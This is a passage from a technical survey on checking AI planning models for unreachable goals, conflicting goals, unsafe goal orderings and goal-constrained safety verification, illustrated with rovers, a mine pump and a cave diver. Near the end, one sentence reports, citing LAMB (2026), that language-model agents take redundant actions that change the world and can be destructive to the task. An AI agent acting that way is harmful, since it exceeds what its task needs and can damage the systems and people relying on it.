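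In the drilling model, an explanation of this kind would be that the rover needs 10 more units of power at the start. The method of Eifler and colleagues would need an extension to find it, because their resources can only run down. A hole of depth 6 instead of 7 would also work, since power would then go from 75 to 15, 40 and 10. A larger charge of 35 units would not work, even though it raises the available budget from 90 to the required 100. The rover would still have too little power to drill before charging, and charging first would take it to 110, above the original capacity of 100. Comparing budgets can therefore prove that a goal is unreachable but not that it is reachable, because the order of actions also matters.

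### Places that every plan must pass

An explanation can give the point at which the mission gets stuck instead of a change in the limits. In *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, Sarwar and Ray (2025) look for waypoints that every plan must pass through, then report the first one the system cannot reach. Like Braman, they work with hybrid automata.

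Their main example is a rover on a 5 × 5 grid whose cells are numbered row by row. It starts in cell 11, has to collect soil in cell 1 and rock in cell 14, and must finish at the base station in cell 25. Mountains and craters block some of the cells. The method has three steps:

1. Ignore the battery and list every path from start to finish up to a chosen length.
2. Find the longest sequence of cells that all the paths visit in the same order. Here it is 6, 1, 2, 3, 8, 13 and 14, between the start and the finish.
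3. Put the battery back into the model and use a model checker to test whether the rover can reach each of these cells in turn.

The rover starts with 10 units of charge. It uses charge at a rate of 1 in ordinary cells, 2 in the sampling cells and 3 on slopes, and the checker found that cell 13 was the first cell the rover could not reach. If each cell takes one unit of time to cross, the rover uses 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 units of charge in cells 11, 6, 1 and 2, and another 3 on the slope in cell 3. It enters cell 8 with 2 units left, but cell 8 is also a slope and takes 3 to cross. An engineer who learns that the rover gets stuck before cell 13 can look for the problem there and rule out the base station and the rock sample as causes.

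Computing the explanation took half a second when the limit on path length was 12 and only three paths existed. With a limit of 20, there were 34,361 paths, and the computation took nearly four seconds and over 470 MB of memory. The slowest case, a warehouse robot on a 10 × 10 grid, took 25 seconds. Listing the paths soon becomes the largest part of the computation, because their number grows exponentially with the limit.

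The limit also affects which waypoints the method finds. In a 6 × 6 warehouse, it found six waypoints when paths could have up to 12 moves, but only four when they could have up to 17, because some of the longer paths went around the other two. Both times the robot got stuck at the same cell. In two of the six types of problem that Sarwar and Ray tested, the only points common to all paths were the start and the goal, so the explanation showed little more than that the goal was unreachable. The checker applies the limit as well, so when it finds no plan, it has ruled out only plans up to that length. Sarwar and Ray note that planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, which means that no program can settle every case.

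### Repairing the action descriptions

A goal may also be unreachable only in the model, because the engineer described an action wrongly. Changing the system, for example by fitting a bigger battery, would then waste money. *Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems* (Welt, Lodemann and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the smallest set of state variables whose removal makes the goal reachable. Removing a variable deletes every precondition and effect that contains it. Variables in the goal cannot be removed.

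One example has two actions and five true-or-false variables. The first action requires x and y, and makes z and p true. The second requires z, and makes q true but p false. At the start only x is true, and the goal is to have both p and q true. Neither action can begin, because nothing makes y true and only the first action makes z true. If the engineer removes y from the first action's requirements, the goal can be reached by performing the first action, then the second, then the first again.

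A program could find y by trying every set of variables, smallest first, but n removable variables have 2ⁿ possible sets. Welt and colleagues use failed attempts to rule out other sets. If removing x alone fails, any successful set must contain y or z, the other two removable variables. The program next tries a smallest set that meets this condition, say z alone. That fails too, and so does removing x and z together, so every successful set must contain y. The program then tries y alone, which works. In general, it keeps a list of such conditions and always tries a smallest set that satisfies all of them.

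Welt and colleagues compared the two approaches on problems adapted from a 2016 planning competition. The paper gives a total of 475 problems, but its counts for the nine types add up to 388. Of these, the new method solved 329 and trying every set solved 50. Trying every set was sometimes faster when removing very few variables was enough, but it produced no results when the smallest correction had more than about 12 variables. Welt and colleagues point out that these problems may not resemble the mistakes people make when writing models, and say they know of no collection of real ones. The experiment therefore shows that the method finds small corrections quickly, but it doesn't show that the corrections identify the actual mistake.

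In the drilling rover example, no plan existed after the first repair. Removing the power variable would have made the uplink reachable and pointed to the real problem. Removing the variable that records whether the buffer is full would also have made the uplink reachable. That correction is just as small, but it would have brought back the original fault, in which the rover uplinks without data. An engineer therefore has to examine a minimal correction before accepting it, and should repeat the earlier checks afterwards.

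Other methods make more specific repairs. Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues (*A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects*, 2023) address actions whose descriptions lack an effect, such as a drilling action that never marks the buffer as full. They add actions that insert missing effects, then run a planner on the extended problem. The resulting plan achieves the goal and lists the insertions it needed. The same researchers report better repairs when the program also receives some observed actions (*On the Gains from Using Action Observations in Domain Repair*, 2025). Sheng and Bercher (*Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, 2026) study repairs that must satisfy requirements written in a form of temporal logic. For the rover, such a requirement could forbid any repair that lets it uplink before drilling.

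Most research on changing the actions of a planning model aims to make a goal reachable, according to the overview *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026). *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) instead looks for the fewest changes that make an undesirable state unreachable. Some of the repairs it reports are correct by that standard but useless in practice. In a model with toy blocks, one repair allowed an action only when a block was sitting on top of itself, which never happens, so no plan could use the action. In a satellite model, another repair let the satellite calibrate an instrument only if the instrument was already calibrated. The paper suggests preventing repairs of the first kind by restricting which changes the program may make.

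## Can all the goals be achieved together?

A mission's goals may conflict even if each one is reachable. Engineers use "conflict" for three different situations, each of which needs its own check. The table shows these checks applied to the two-site vehicle, whose goals are to visit A and to visit B.

| Question | What to search for | Answer with 3 units of battery |
|---|---|---|
| Can all the goals hold in one state? | a run that satisfies F (g₁ and … and gₙ) | No. The vehicle is never in two places at once. |
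| Can one run achieve each goal at some time? | a run that satisfies F g₁ and … and F gₙ | Yes. The run base 3 → A 2 → base 1 → B 0 is a witness. |
| Is there a circumstance in which normally compatible goals cannot all hold? | a condition φ such that no run satisfies φ and all the goals, although dropping any one goal leaves a run that does | Yes, if the battery may also start at 2. |

Starting with 2 units is such a circumstance because the vehicle can still visit either site, but visiting both takes 3 moves.

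Checking the wrong formula can raise a false alarm or hide a real conflict. An operator who wants both sites visited doesn't want the vehicle at both at once, so the "no" in the first row is harmless. Using F instead of G for a maintenance goal can hide a conflict. Suppose a vehicle must report to shore and stay hidden throughout. The formula "F reported and F hidden" accepts a run in which the vehicle hides first and then surfaces beside a hostile ship.

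The check becomes simpler if the model has markers that record which sites have been visited, as the goal task network did. "F at_A and F at_B" then means the same as "F (A_visited and B_visited)", so the engineer can check a list of visits by searching for a single state.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

Suppose the vehicle may now stop before its battery is flat and has three goals: visit A, visit B, and end at base.

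| Goals | Moves needed | Possible with 3 units? |
|---|---|---|
| A visited, B visited | 3 | yes |
| A visited, end at base | 2 | yes |
| B visited, end at base | 2 | yes |
| all three | 4 | no |

Checking the goals in pairs would not reveal the conflict. Checking them all at once does, but if a mission has twenty goals, knowing only that they conflict doesn't help an engineer decide which to change. The engineer needs a minimal conflicting set, which is a set of goals that the system cannot achieve together, although it can achieve the rest if any one is dropped. In this example, the set contains all three goals.

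For GRAVITAS, Bride and colleagues propose finding such a set by divide and conquer, using PAT to test whether a given group of goals is achievable. In the procedure below, S starts as the full list of goals, which an earlier run has shown cannot all be achieved together. K starts empty and holds goals that every later check must include.

```
minimise(S, K):
    if S has only one goal: return S
    split S into two halves, S1 and S2
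    if S1 + K is unachievable: return minimise(S1, K)
    if S2 + K is unachievable: return minimise(S2, K)
    M1 = minimise(S1, K + S2)
    M2 = minimise(S2, K + M1)
    return M1 + M2
```

The printed version of the procedure lacks the rule for a single goal, so it would never finish. With that rule added, the procedure works because dropping a goal never makes the remaining ones harder to achieve. If the goals in one half conflict by themselves, the procedure can discard the other half. Otherwise, the conflict involves goals from both halves, so the procedure holds one half fixed while it shrinks the other.

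For example, suppose we add a fourth goal P, taking a photo at base, which uses no energy, and the first split gives {A, P} and {B, base}.

| Run | Goals checked together | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, P | achievable | |
| 2 | B, base | achievable | The conflict needs goals from both halves. |
| 3 | A, B, base | unachievable | P plays no part, and A does. |
| 4 | A, B | achievable | base is needed for the conflict. |
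| 5 | A, base | achievable | B is needed for the conflict. |

The procedure isolates {A, B, base} in five runs. If it had tried P before A at the third step, it would have taken six. The four goals have 15 non-empty subsets, so testing every subset would take 15 runs.

With so few goals, the engineer can use even fewer runs by leaving out one goal at a time and putting it back only if the remaining goals no longer conflict. This takes one run per goal, so four here. Halving is faster when only a few goals in a long list conflict. If exactly two of 64 goals conflict, halving needs at most 22 runs, while leaving out one goal at a time needs 64. Both methods find one minimal conflicting set, but a mission may have several.

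### A report that would give the vehicle away

Bride and colleagues illustrate conflicting goals with an underwater vehicle that has finished its survey and has to report the results. If a friendly ship is in range, the vehicle sends its report by sound and stays submerged. Otherwise it surfaces and uses a satellite. It must also avoid contact with hostile ships, and surfacing within range of one counts as contact. In simplified form, the CSP# model is:

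```
acoustic() = [friendly] send{reported = 1} → report()
surface()  = [!friendly] send{reported = 1; if (hostile) contact = 1} → report()
report()   = acoustic() [] surface()
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and `[]` lets either task run. PAT searches for a state in which the vehicle has reported and has had no contact. It finds none, so Bride and colleagues conclude that the two goals are incompatible.

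That "no" depends on which ships are nearby. Nothing in the printed code changes `friendly` or `hostile`, so their starting values decide the answer:

| Friendly ship in range? | Hostile ship in range? | Can the vehicle report without contact? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes, by sound |
| yes | no | yes, by sound |
| no | no | yes, by satellite |
| no | yes | no |

The goals conflict in only one of the four cases. If the engineer left the starting values open, PAT would find values that let all the goals be achieved and return a witness. So a search for one good run finds this conflict only if the engineer already suspects the circumstance and sets the starting values to match. Checking every combination works for two yes-or-no facts, but ten such facts have 1,024 combinations.

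To resolve the conflict, Bride and colleagues add a task that moves the vehicle away when a hostile ship is in range and then tries to report again. PAT now finds a plan. The plan works only if the move takes the vehicle out of range, so it would fail against a ship that follows.

### Finding every minimal conflicting set

Sometimes no extra task can resolve a conflict, and the operators have to give up a goal, so they need to know all the trade-offs. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, compute every minimal conflicting set, which they call a minimal unsolvable goal subset. In their example, two trucks have three packages to deliver, but one truck has no fuel and the other has 13 units. This fuel is enough to deliver any two packages but not all three, so the three deliveries form the only minimal set. With 16 units, all three packages can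 be delivered.

Such sets explain why a plan leaves out a goal. In one test problem, a rover has to collect soil data, rock data and a high-resolution image within a limited budget. The minimal sets are {soil, image} and {rock, image}. An operator who wonders why the plan has no image can be told that taking it would mean giving up both the soil and the rock data.

The sets are easy to misread, though. In an elevator problem with four passengers, p0 to p3, the minimal sets are {p0, p1, p3}, {p0, p2}, {p1, p2} and {p2, p3}. Transporting p2 therefore rules out everybody else, while p3 can still travel with either p0 or p1. The paper incorrectly states that transporting p3 rules out everybody else.

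Eifler and colleagues find the minimal unachievable sets by calling a planner on different groups of goals. A set is minimal if removing any one of its goals makes the rest achievable. Their weakening search starts with all the goals and removes one at a time while the rest remain unachievable. Their strengthening search starts with no goals and adds them one at a time. For the vehicle with the free photo, weakening needs only five tests, one on all four goals and four on the groups of three, if it skips subsets of groups already known to be achievable. Strengthening would test 14 of the 15 non-empty subsets. Weakening does well here because the conflict involves nearly all the goals, but strengthening does better when small groups already conflict. In the worst case, the number of planner calls grows exponentially with the number of goals for both searches.

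The planner calls repeat a lot of work because they explore the same states and differ only in their goals. In *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues therefore search the states only once, using one of two methods. The symbolic method builds a compact formula for all the states reachable within the budget and tests each group of goals against it. The other method goes through the states one by one, records the largest groups of goals achieved so far, and skips any state from which it can show that nothing new is achievable.

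The minimal conflicting sets follow from those largest groups. For the vehicle, the groups are {A, B, P}, {A, base, P} and {B, base, P}. A conflicting set must contain at least one goal missing from each of them. The missing goals are base, B and A, which gives {A, B, base}. (The paper's printed rule, which adds one goal to each group and keeps the smallest results, would wrongly include P.)

The researchers compared the methods on 1,517 problems adapted from planning competitions. They limited each plan's cost to a fraction of the lowest known cost of achieving all the goals, and gave each method 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory.

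| Budget | Solved by repeated planner calls | Solved by the symbolic method | Solved by the state-by-state method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,026 | 1,152 | 1,189 |
| 50% | 690 | 866 | 917 |
| 75% | 522 | 729 | 745 |

The problems get harder as the budget grows. At 75%, the best method solved only about half of them. Eifler and colleagues also extended the analysis to goals about order, such as delivering one package before another, by translating temporal logic formulas into ordinary goals. They judge this reasonably effective for up to four or five such goals.

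To handle larger problems, the group gave up exactness in *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations* (Eifler, Fišer and colleagues, 2024). They first train a neural network to suggest the next action in each state, then search only the plans that stay close to its suggestions, for example those that depart from them at most three times. With that limit, the program finished at least as many problems as the exact method in all 12 problem types. One type, based on unloading transport aircraft at Airbus, includes problems of realistic size that the exact method cannot handle.

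The restricted search can report conflicts that don't exist. In the paper's example with four goals, the true minimal conflicting sets are {g1, g2, g3}, {g1, g4} and {g2, g4}. If the program follows the network exactly, g1 and g4 each look unachievable. With one departure allowed, g1 and g2 appear to conflict, although a plan achieves both. As with any incomplete search, only the positive results are certain, because the program has found a plan for each group of goals it reports as achievable.

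It is also unclear whether the network is always worth using. On problems small enough to solve exactly, stopping the exact search early gave good approximations sooner than using the network in 9 of the 12 types. The network helped more on larger problems with the 75% budget. In four types, searches limited by the number of departures found within 30 minutes that more than twice as large a share of the possible goal combinations was achievable.

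### Goals that conflict only in some circumstances

Planners look for conflicts in a given situation. Requirements engineers, who specify what a system should do before anyone builds it, also want to find the situations that cause conflicts. They call such a situation a boundary condition. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (Zhong, Wan and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to van Lamsweerde and colleagues in 1998.

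The standard example is a controller for a pump in a mine. It has two goals and one domain property, which is a fact about the surroundings:

- No flooding: G (high → X pump). When the water is high, the pump is on in the next step.
- No explosion: G (methane → X not pump). When there is methane, the pump is off in the next step.
- Pump effect: G ((pump and X pump) → X X not high). After the pump has been on for two steps, the water is not high in the following one.

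A check can find a run that satisfies all the goals, because the water might never rise. But if high water and methane ever occur together, expressed as F (high and methane), the goals require the pump to be both on and off in the next step.

In general, a formula φ is a boundary condition for a set of goals if it meets three clauses:

1. Inconsistency: no run satisfies the domain properties, φ and all the goals.
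2. Minimality: for each goal, some run satisfies the domain properties, φ and all the other goals.
3. Non-triviality: φ is not equivalent to the statement that at least one goal fails.

F (high and methane) meets all three clauses. The first holds because of the contradiction over the pump. The second holds because the remaining goals can be met if either goal is dropped: without No explosion, the pump can run for one step after the alarm, and without No flooding, it can stay off. The third holds because a goal can also fail without this circumstance, for example if the water is high, there is no methane, and the pump stays off.

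Here the domain properties replace the transition system, and a run is any infinite sequence of states that they allow. A satisfiability checker, which decides whether any run satisfies a given formula, can test the clauses for a proposed φ, but finding formulas to propose is harder.

### Why the searches return too many conditions

Zhong and colleagues start with a formula stating that at least one goal fails, which violates only the non-triviality clause. Their program, LOGION, makes small edits to this formula, such as replacing "always" with "eventually" or deleting a symbol. It scores each edited formula by how many clauses it meets, moves to the best one, and repeats. The approach works because boundary conditions tend to resemble one another, so LOGION can often get from one to another with a few edits.

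LOGION was tested on 16 specifications against two earlier programs. It found boundary conditions in 15 specifications within an hour, although on the two largest of these it succeeded in only some of its ten runs. A genetic algorithm that recombines and mutates formulas found some in 11 within an hour, and a program that derives conditions from a logical structure called a tableau found some in 5 within three hours. All three programs failed on a specification with 21 goals, for which testing a single formula takes 24 calls to the satisfiability checker: one for inconsistency, 21 for minimality and two for non-triviality.

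For the mine pump, LOGION found about 27,100 boundary conditions per run, compared with about 75 for the genetic algorithm. An engineer cannot review 27,100 formulas, and the pump has only one conflict to find.

One way to shorten the list is to drop any condition that implies another. "High water and methane now" implies "high water and methane at some time", so only the latter needs to stay. *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (Luo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) shows that this leaves many duplicates. One remaining condition describes a state with high water, no methane and the pump on, followed by any of five states. In four of the five, the pump is off, which simply breaks No flooding. In the fifth, high water and methane occur together. The condition therefore repeats the old conflict and adds irrelevant cases, but both conditions stay on the list because neither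 implies the other.

Luo and colleagues instead drop a condition if it stops being a boundary condition once another one is ruled out. In their mine-pump runs, a genetic search found 40.7 conditions on average. The implication filter left 4.5, and their filter left 1.4.

A short list can still contain the wrong formula. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals*, point out that the following formula meets all three clauses for the two pump goals:

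(high and X not pump) or F (methane and X pump)

This formula describes runs that break the goal No flooding at the start or the goal No explosion at some point. That is almost the trivial statement that some goal fails, and it leaves out high water and methane occurring together. Both filters still prefer such very general formulas to F (high and methane) because they cover more runs.

The results of Luo and colleagues seem to contain an example. They also built a search that rules out each condition as it finds it, and stops when a test proves that no others remain. On the mine pump, it stopped after one condition in each of ten runs. That condition cannot have been F (high and methane). The test succeeds only if some goal can no longer fail while the others hold. Even if high water and methane never coincide, the pump can still break one goal without the other, by staying off when the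 water is high or running when there is methane. The search must have ended with a broader and probably less useful formula.

Xia and colleagues argue that a useful condition should describe one sequence of events, without an "or". Their method merges a run that breaks only the No explosion goal (methane, then pump on) with a run that breaks only the No flooding goal (high water, then pump off). The merged run begins with high water and methane together. Either pump setting then breaks a goal, so an engineer can see at once what causes the conflict.

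### Rewriting the goals

Extra resources can resolve some conflicts. For example, a fourth unit of battery would resolve the two-site vehicle's conflict. But a pump can't be on and off at once, whatever the resources, so the mine's engineers have to change a goal. Zhong and colleagues cite a repair by Emmanuel Letier that weakens No flooding to G ((high and not methane) → X pump). The pump then stays off whenever there is methane. The opposite repair weakens No explosion to G ((methane and not high) → X not pump), so that the pump runs whenever the water is high.

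A program called ACoRe searches for such repairs automatically. Its input is the domain properties, the goals and a list of boundary conditions. It leaves the domain properties alone, because they describe facts, and changes the goals by replacing symbols or by swapping parts between formulas. It then rates each new set of goals on four points:

- whether the goals are consistent with each other and with the domain;
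- what share of the boundary conditions they resolve, where a condition counts as resolved if some run satisfies both it and the new goals;
- how few characters differ from the original text;
- how many of the runs allowed by either version are allowed by both.

Without the last two ratings, ACoRe could resolve every conflict by making the goals meaningless. One of its search methods uses a weighted sum of the four ratings, with 70% of the weight on the share of resolved conditions.

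In tests on 25 specifications, ACoRe's two genetic algorithms found at least one repair for every specification, after examining at most 1,000 candidates per run. The different search methods usually left an engineer between one and eight repairs to choose from. Eight of the specifications had a repair written by a person, and ACoRe reproduced three of these, including one for the mine pump. Its other repairs may still be good, since a conflict can have several good solutions, but an engineer has to read them.

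An engineer also can't rely on a new search for boundary conditions to confirm a repair. After Letier's change, the two pump goals can no longer require opposite settings, yet the formula "(high and not methane and X not pump) or F (methane and X pump)" still meets all three clauses of the definition of a boundary condition. The ratings can't settle which repair is better either. Both pump repairs are consistent and resolve the conflict, and ACoRe can generate either, but when high water and methane occur together, one repair lets the mine flood and the other runs a pump in explosive gas.

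## Is every order of pursuing the goals safe?

A submersible has two goals: to collect rocks near its base and to photograph a wreck on the far side of a ridge. Each goal is reachable, and the two don't conflict, because the submersible can photograph the wreck, come back, and then collect the rocks. But if it collects the rocks first, it is too heavy to clear the ridge. What happens then depends on what else it can do:

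| With the rocks on board, the submersible can | Can it still photograph the wreck? |
|---|---|
| only try the ridge | No, it is stuck on the near side. |
| put the rocks down and collect them again later | Yes, with extra work. |
| squeeze through a gap hung with fishing nets | Yes, but it may get caught. |

A search for one good run can return the wreck-first plan and stop there, so the engineer learns nothing about the other order.

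Koehler and Hoffmann (2011), in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, define the first two cases for any goals A and B. Both definitions consider every reachable state in which the system has just achieved A while B is still false. If no plan achieves B from any of these states, the ordering is forced, and B must come before A or at the same time. If the only plans that achieve B temporarily undo A, the ordering is merely reasonable. Deciding whether either ordering holds is at least as hard as planning. Koehler and Hoffmann wanted to use orderings to speed up planners, and they found that most test problems of the time contained no forced ones.

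For a safety check, the definition of a forced ordering is too strict, because achieving A first must fail every time. Suppose the submersible can clear the ridge with a light load but not with a full one. Then no forced ordering exists, yet a full load still strands it. An engineer can search for a single such trap with a CTL formula, in which EF means "some run leads to a state where":

EF (rocks and not wreck and not EF wreck)

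Here `rocks` and `wreck` are markers that record what the submersible has done. A witness ends in a state where the submersible has the rocks and can no longer get the photograph. The formula is also true if the submersible collects the rocks and then wastes its battery driving in circles, so the engineer has to judge whether the order caused the failure.

### Writing an order as a formula

In the third case, the submersible achieves both goals but takes a risk on the way. To find such runs, engineers need a rule about which events may happen before others. Another LTL operator, W or "weak until", helps express such a rule. It works like U, except that p W q also holds if q never becomes true and p stays true forever.

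| Requirement | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| b never before a | (not b) W a | No rocks before the wreck photograph. |
| a must hold until b | a U b | Stay submerged until the hostile ship is out of range. |
| never c on the way to the goal g | (not c) U g | Keep out of the gap until the mission is complete. |

The choice between W and U matters when the awaited event may never happen. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023), which is about turning spoken-style commands into LTL, includes a form with W. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) uses U for a similar rule, with the example that if a robot enters location 1, it must not have visited location 2 before. A robot that visits neither location obeys the rule as worded but violates the formula with U. Both operators also accept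 a run on which a and b first become true in the same state. To exclude such runs, an engineer can write (not b) W (a and not b).

A more common mistake is to require the right order without forbidding the wrong one. Menghi and colleagues discuss a robot that should visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F (kitchen and F office), but the robot can satisfy this by going to the office, the kitchen and the office again. The formula also needs the condition (not office) U kitchen. They collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and derived 22 patterns with ready-made formulas. When they applied the patterns to 441 other requirements, nearly all from development tools that practitioners use, they found most of the requirements ambiguous. For instance, "Visit the kitchen and the office" could mean in that order or in any order.

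### Asking for an undesirable plan

Once an engineer has written down a rule, a model checker can search for a plan that breaks it. *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, the 2005 NASA paper by Smith, Holzmann and colleagues, describes how to do this with Spin. The engineers state a property that every desirable plan should have. If Spin finds a run without that property, the planner's model permits an undesirable plan, and the engineers tighten the model. Havelund and colleagues, who continued this work, compare the method with the usual practice of checking about a hundred sample plans by hand. They applied the method to the model for the Earth-observing satellite, whose designers feared that one activity might read the data recorder while another was writing to it. Spin found no such overlap, though it did not search all the states.

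The 2005 work also produced a counterexample that later researchers disputed. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Verification of Planning Domain Models*, recount the case. A system has a buffer for four blocks of data and must schedule five data-producing activities. Two data-consuming activities can free space. The engineers claimed that every plan schedules all five data-producing activities, and Spin returned a run that doesn't:

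- consume, consume: the buffer is empty, so nothing changes
- produce, produce, produce, produce: the buffer is full
- produce: no room

Shrinah and Eder object that no sound planner would return this run, because the planner's goal is to schedule five data-producing activities and the run contains only four. They call such a run an unreachable counterexample. They worry that a designer who tries to remove one may restrict the model needlessly, block plans the mission needs and perhaps introduce real faults.

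A repair could easily make the goal unreachable. For example, a designer might require all the data to be produced before any is consumed. But the buffer holds only four blocks, so the fifth data-producing activity could never run.

They are right about what a sound planner would return, but the run still points to a fault in the model. An activity that consumes data shouldn't be able to start on an empty buffer, just as the drilling rover shouldn't have been able to uplink before it drilled. If each consuming activity frees one block, running both on an empty buffer is the only way to get stuck. A guard requiring data in the buffer removes this dead end without blocking any useful plan. The dead end would also matter in practice if the system started activities before it had a complete plan, because it couldn't go back and choose another order.

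### Counting only runs that reach the goal

Shrinah and Eder's remedy is to accept a counterexample only if it breaks the safety rule and also achieves the goal. Let g be the goal and p a condition that should be true in every state. Their method has three steps:

1. Check that g is reachable.
2. Add "not g" to the guard of every move, so that nothing more happens once the system has achieved the goal.
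3. Check the property not (F not p and F g) on the modified model.

The first step guards against a vacuous pass. The drilling rover's ordering check would have passed vacuously before the power repair, because no run reached an uplink. The second step is necessary because F ignores order. Without it, the checker could return a run that achieves the goal safely but breaks the rule afterwards, when a planner would already have stopped. Some model checkers consider only infinite runs, so with those the engineer must also let the system stay in the goal state forever.

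If the third step yields a counterexample, the model allows an unsafe route to the goal. If it yields none, p is true throughout every run that reaches the goal. The proof printed in 2018 concludes that p is true on all runs, which doesn't follow. The paper's own example, a model of a microwave oven, contradicts this. One run leads to an error state and goes no further, while another heats the food without an error. The method correctly passes this model for the goal of heating food, even though the run into the error state exists.

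Ordering rules need a small change to the formula. Suppose the rule is (not rocks) W wreck, and `wreck` is true only when the submersible takes the photograph. On a run with the correct order, the rule is true at the start but false one step after the photograph, because `rocks` will become true without another photograph before it. This makes "F not p" true, so the checker reports a safe run as a fault. The engineer can avoid this by leaving out the first F and checking not (not p and F g), which tests the rule only from the start of the run. A marker that stays true after the photograph also solves the problem.

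### A diver who must come back

Shrinah and Eder also apply the method to a cave-diving problem from a 2014 planning competition. A diver can carry up to four oxygen tanks and uses one for each swim between neighbouring locations and one for each photograph. The diver enters the cave at L0 and can surface only there. The goal g is to have a photograph of L1 and the diver out of the water. The safety condition p is that whenever the diver is at an underwater location other than L0, the diver has a full tank in hand or there is one left at that location.

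A safe plan takes three tanks: one to swim to L1, one for the photograph and one to swim back. The method changes both the model and the property, and trying these changes separately as well as together gives four checks:

| Check | Do moves stop at the goal? | Property | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | G p | The diver takes one tank, swims to L1 and drowns. |
| 2 | yes | G p | The same run. |
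| 3 | no | not (F not p and F g) | The diver completes the mission safely, dives again with one tank and drowns. |
| 4 | yes | not (F not p and F g) | None. |

The first counterexample is not a plan for this goal, because it produces no photograph and the diver never surfaces. The second check stops the moves at the goal, but this doesn't exclude the counterexample, because the run never reaches the goal. The third check requires the run to reach the goal but allows the diver to continue afterwards, assuming the model lets a diver enter again. A planner would have stopped when the diver surfaced with the photograph, so the third check's counterexample doesn't count either.

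The fourth check finds nothing because a diver without a tank at L1 can't swim back, so no run can contain a drowning and then reach the goal. The same is true of any accident that ends the mission. If the goal requires the vehicle to come home, no run that destroys the vehicle can achieve it, and the constrained check is certain to pass. The check can find a danger only if the run still reaches the goal, as when a trip through the nets happens to succeed.

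The fourth check can also find dangers that the goal fails to exclude. Suppose the operators ask only for the photograph and forget to require the diver's return. The diver can then take two tanks, swim to L1 and use the second for the photograph. This run achieves the goal in the same state where the diver runs out of oxygen, so the check now returns it. A planner that looks for the shortest plan could produce the same run. To prevent this, the engineer would have to add the diver's return to the goal or add the safety condition to the planner's rules.

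### What the check costs

Requiring runs to reach the goal can make the search longer or shorter. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (2020) measures search length as the number of states the tool examines. The first experiment uses four counters that run from 0 to 31, which gives 32⁴ = 1,048,576 combinations. Only one counter affects the goal and the error. The goal is to bring it to 14, and the error occurs at some other value that the researchers vary.

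When the error came before the goal, Spin examined more states with the constraint than without it. An ordinary search stops at the first error, but the constrained search has to continue until it finds a way from the error to the goal. When the error lay beyond the goal, the ordinary search still reported it, while the constrained search had to examine everything up to the goal to show that no unsafe plan existed.

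The model in the second experiment contained no error. It again had five counters from 0 to 15, giving 1,048,576 combinations, and the ordinary search had to examine them all. The constrained search examined fewer because it stopped at the goal. If the deciding counter starts at 0, the constrained search can reach 131,072 combinations when the goal is at 1 and 983,040 when it is at 14, so the saving is large only when the goal is close. These are artificial models in which a single counter determines both the goal and the error, so the figures are weak evidence of how the two searches would compare on a real mission.

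A planner can also do this check. The engineer adds the opposite of the safety rule as a requirement and asks for a plan that achieves the goal. In the second experiment, when the goal was more than three steps away, the planner MIPS-XXL examined more states with this requirement than without it, because tracking the requirement makes the model larger.

Shrinah and Eder argue in the 2018 paper that the planner used for the check need not search exhaustively, provided that the mission uses the same planner. They reason that if it can't find an unsafe plan during the check, it won't find one during the mission either. That is doubtful for planners that rely on rules of thumb. The requirement added for the check changes the problem, so the planner may search in a different direction and miss an unsafe plan that it would return if given only the goal.

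### Dangers the constraint can hide

A passed check covers one goal and one initial state. Shrinah and Eder consider this acceptable because planners also work on one problem at a time, and they suggest running the check just before planning. Before deployment, however, operators may not know which goals the system will pursue. If it can drop any of its ten goals when resources run short, each of the 1,023 possible combinations of remaining goals needs its own check.

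The method also assumes a planner that adds no unnecessary steps. Shrinah and Eder accept a counterexample only if no shorter sequence within it would achieve the goal. In one version of their oven model, a run can enter the error state, return to the start and then heat the food properly. They reject this run because a planner has no reason to include the detour. But the checker would still return it, because the run breaks the rule and then reaches the goal, and neither the formula nor the added guards exclude it. The engineer therefore has to test each counterexample for removable steps and, if it has any, continue the search.

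Many planners do add such steps. Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp note in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* that planners that settle for a good enough plan often include unnecessary actions. Language-model agents do too, and *LAMB* (2026) reports that some of their redundant actions change the state of the world and are irrelevant or even destructive to the task. For systems like these, the detour through the error state is a real danger, and dismissing it would be a mistake.

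Removing the superfluous actions before execution, as Salerno and colleagues do, would make the assumption true again, but it could also remove actions that keep the system safe. For example, a submersible's check for nearby ships before it surfaces may contribute nothing to the goal, and a program that removes every action the goal doesn't need would then delete it. The engineer should therefore test the shortened plan against the safety rules.

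Another option is to put the safety rule into the planner's own model, which Shrinah and Eder recommend as an additional safeguard. The 2005 researchers considered this but dropped it because the standard planning language couldn't yet express rules about whole plans. A 2006 version of the language can state, for example, that if a spacecraft takes and stores an image, it must uplink the image later. A sound planner will then never return a plan that breaks the rule, whatever the goal and however many detours the plan takes. But the rule only masks errors in the rest of the model, and if those errors make every plan look unsafe, the planner won't find one.

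None of these measures deals with missions that stop halfway. This objection rests on how the constrained check works, and no experiment has tested it. A planner returns only complete plans, but the system carrying them out may not complete them. Suppose the diver enters the cave with three tanks, the first photograph is blurred, and the diver takes another, which uses up the last tank at L1. No planner would have planned this, although the model allows each action. The run never reaches the goal, so the fourth check ignores it, while the first check would treat it as a violation.

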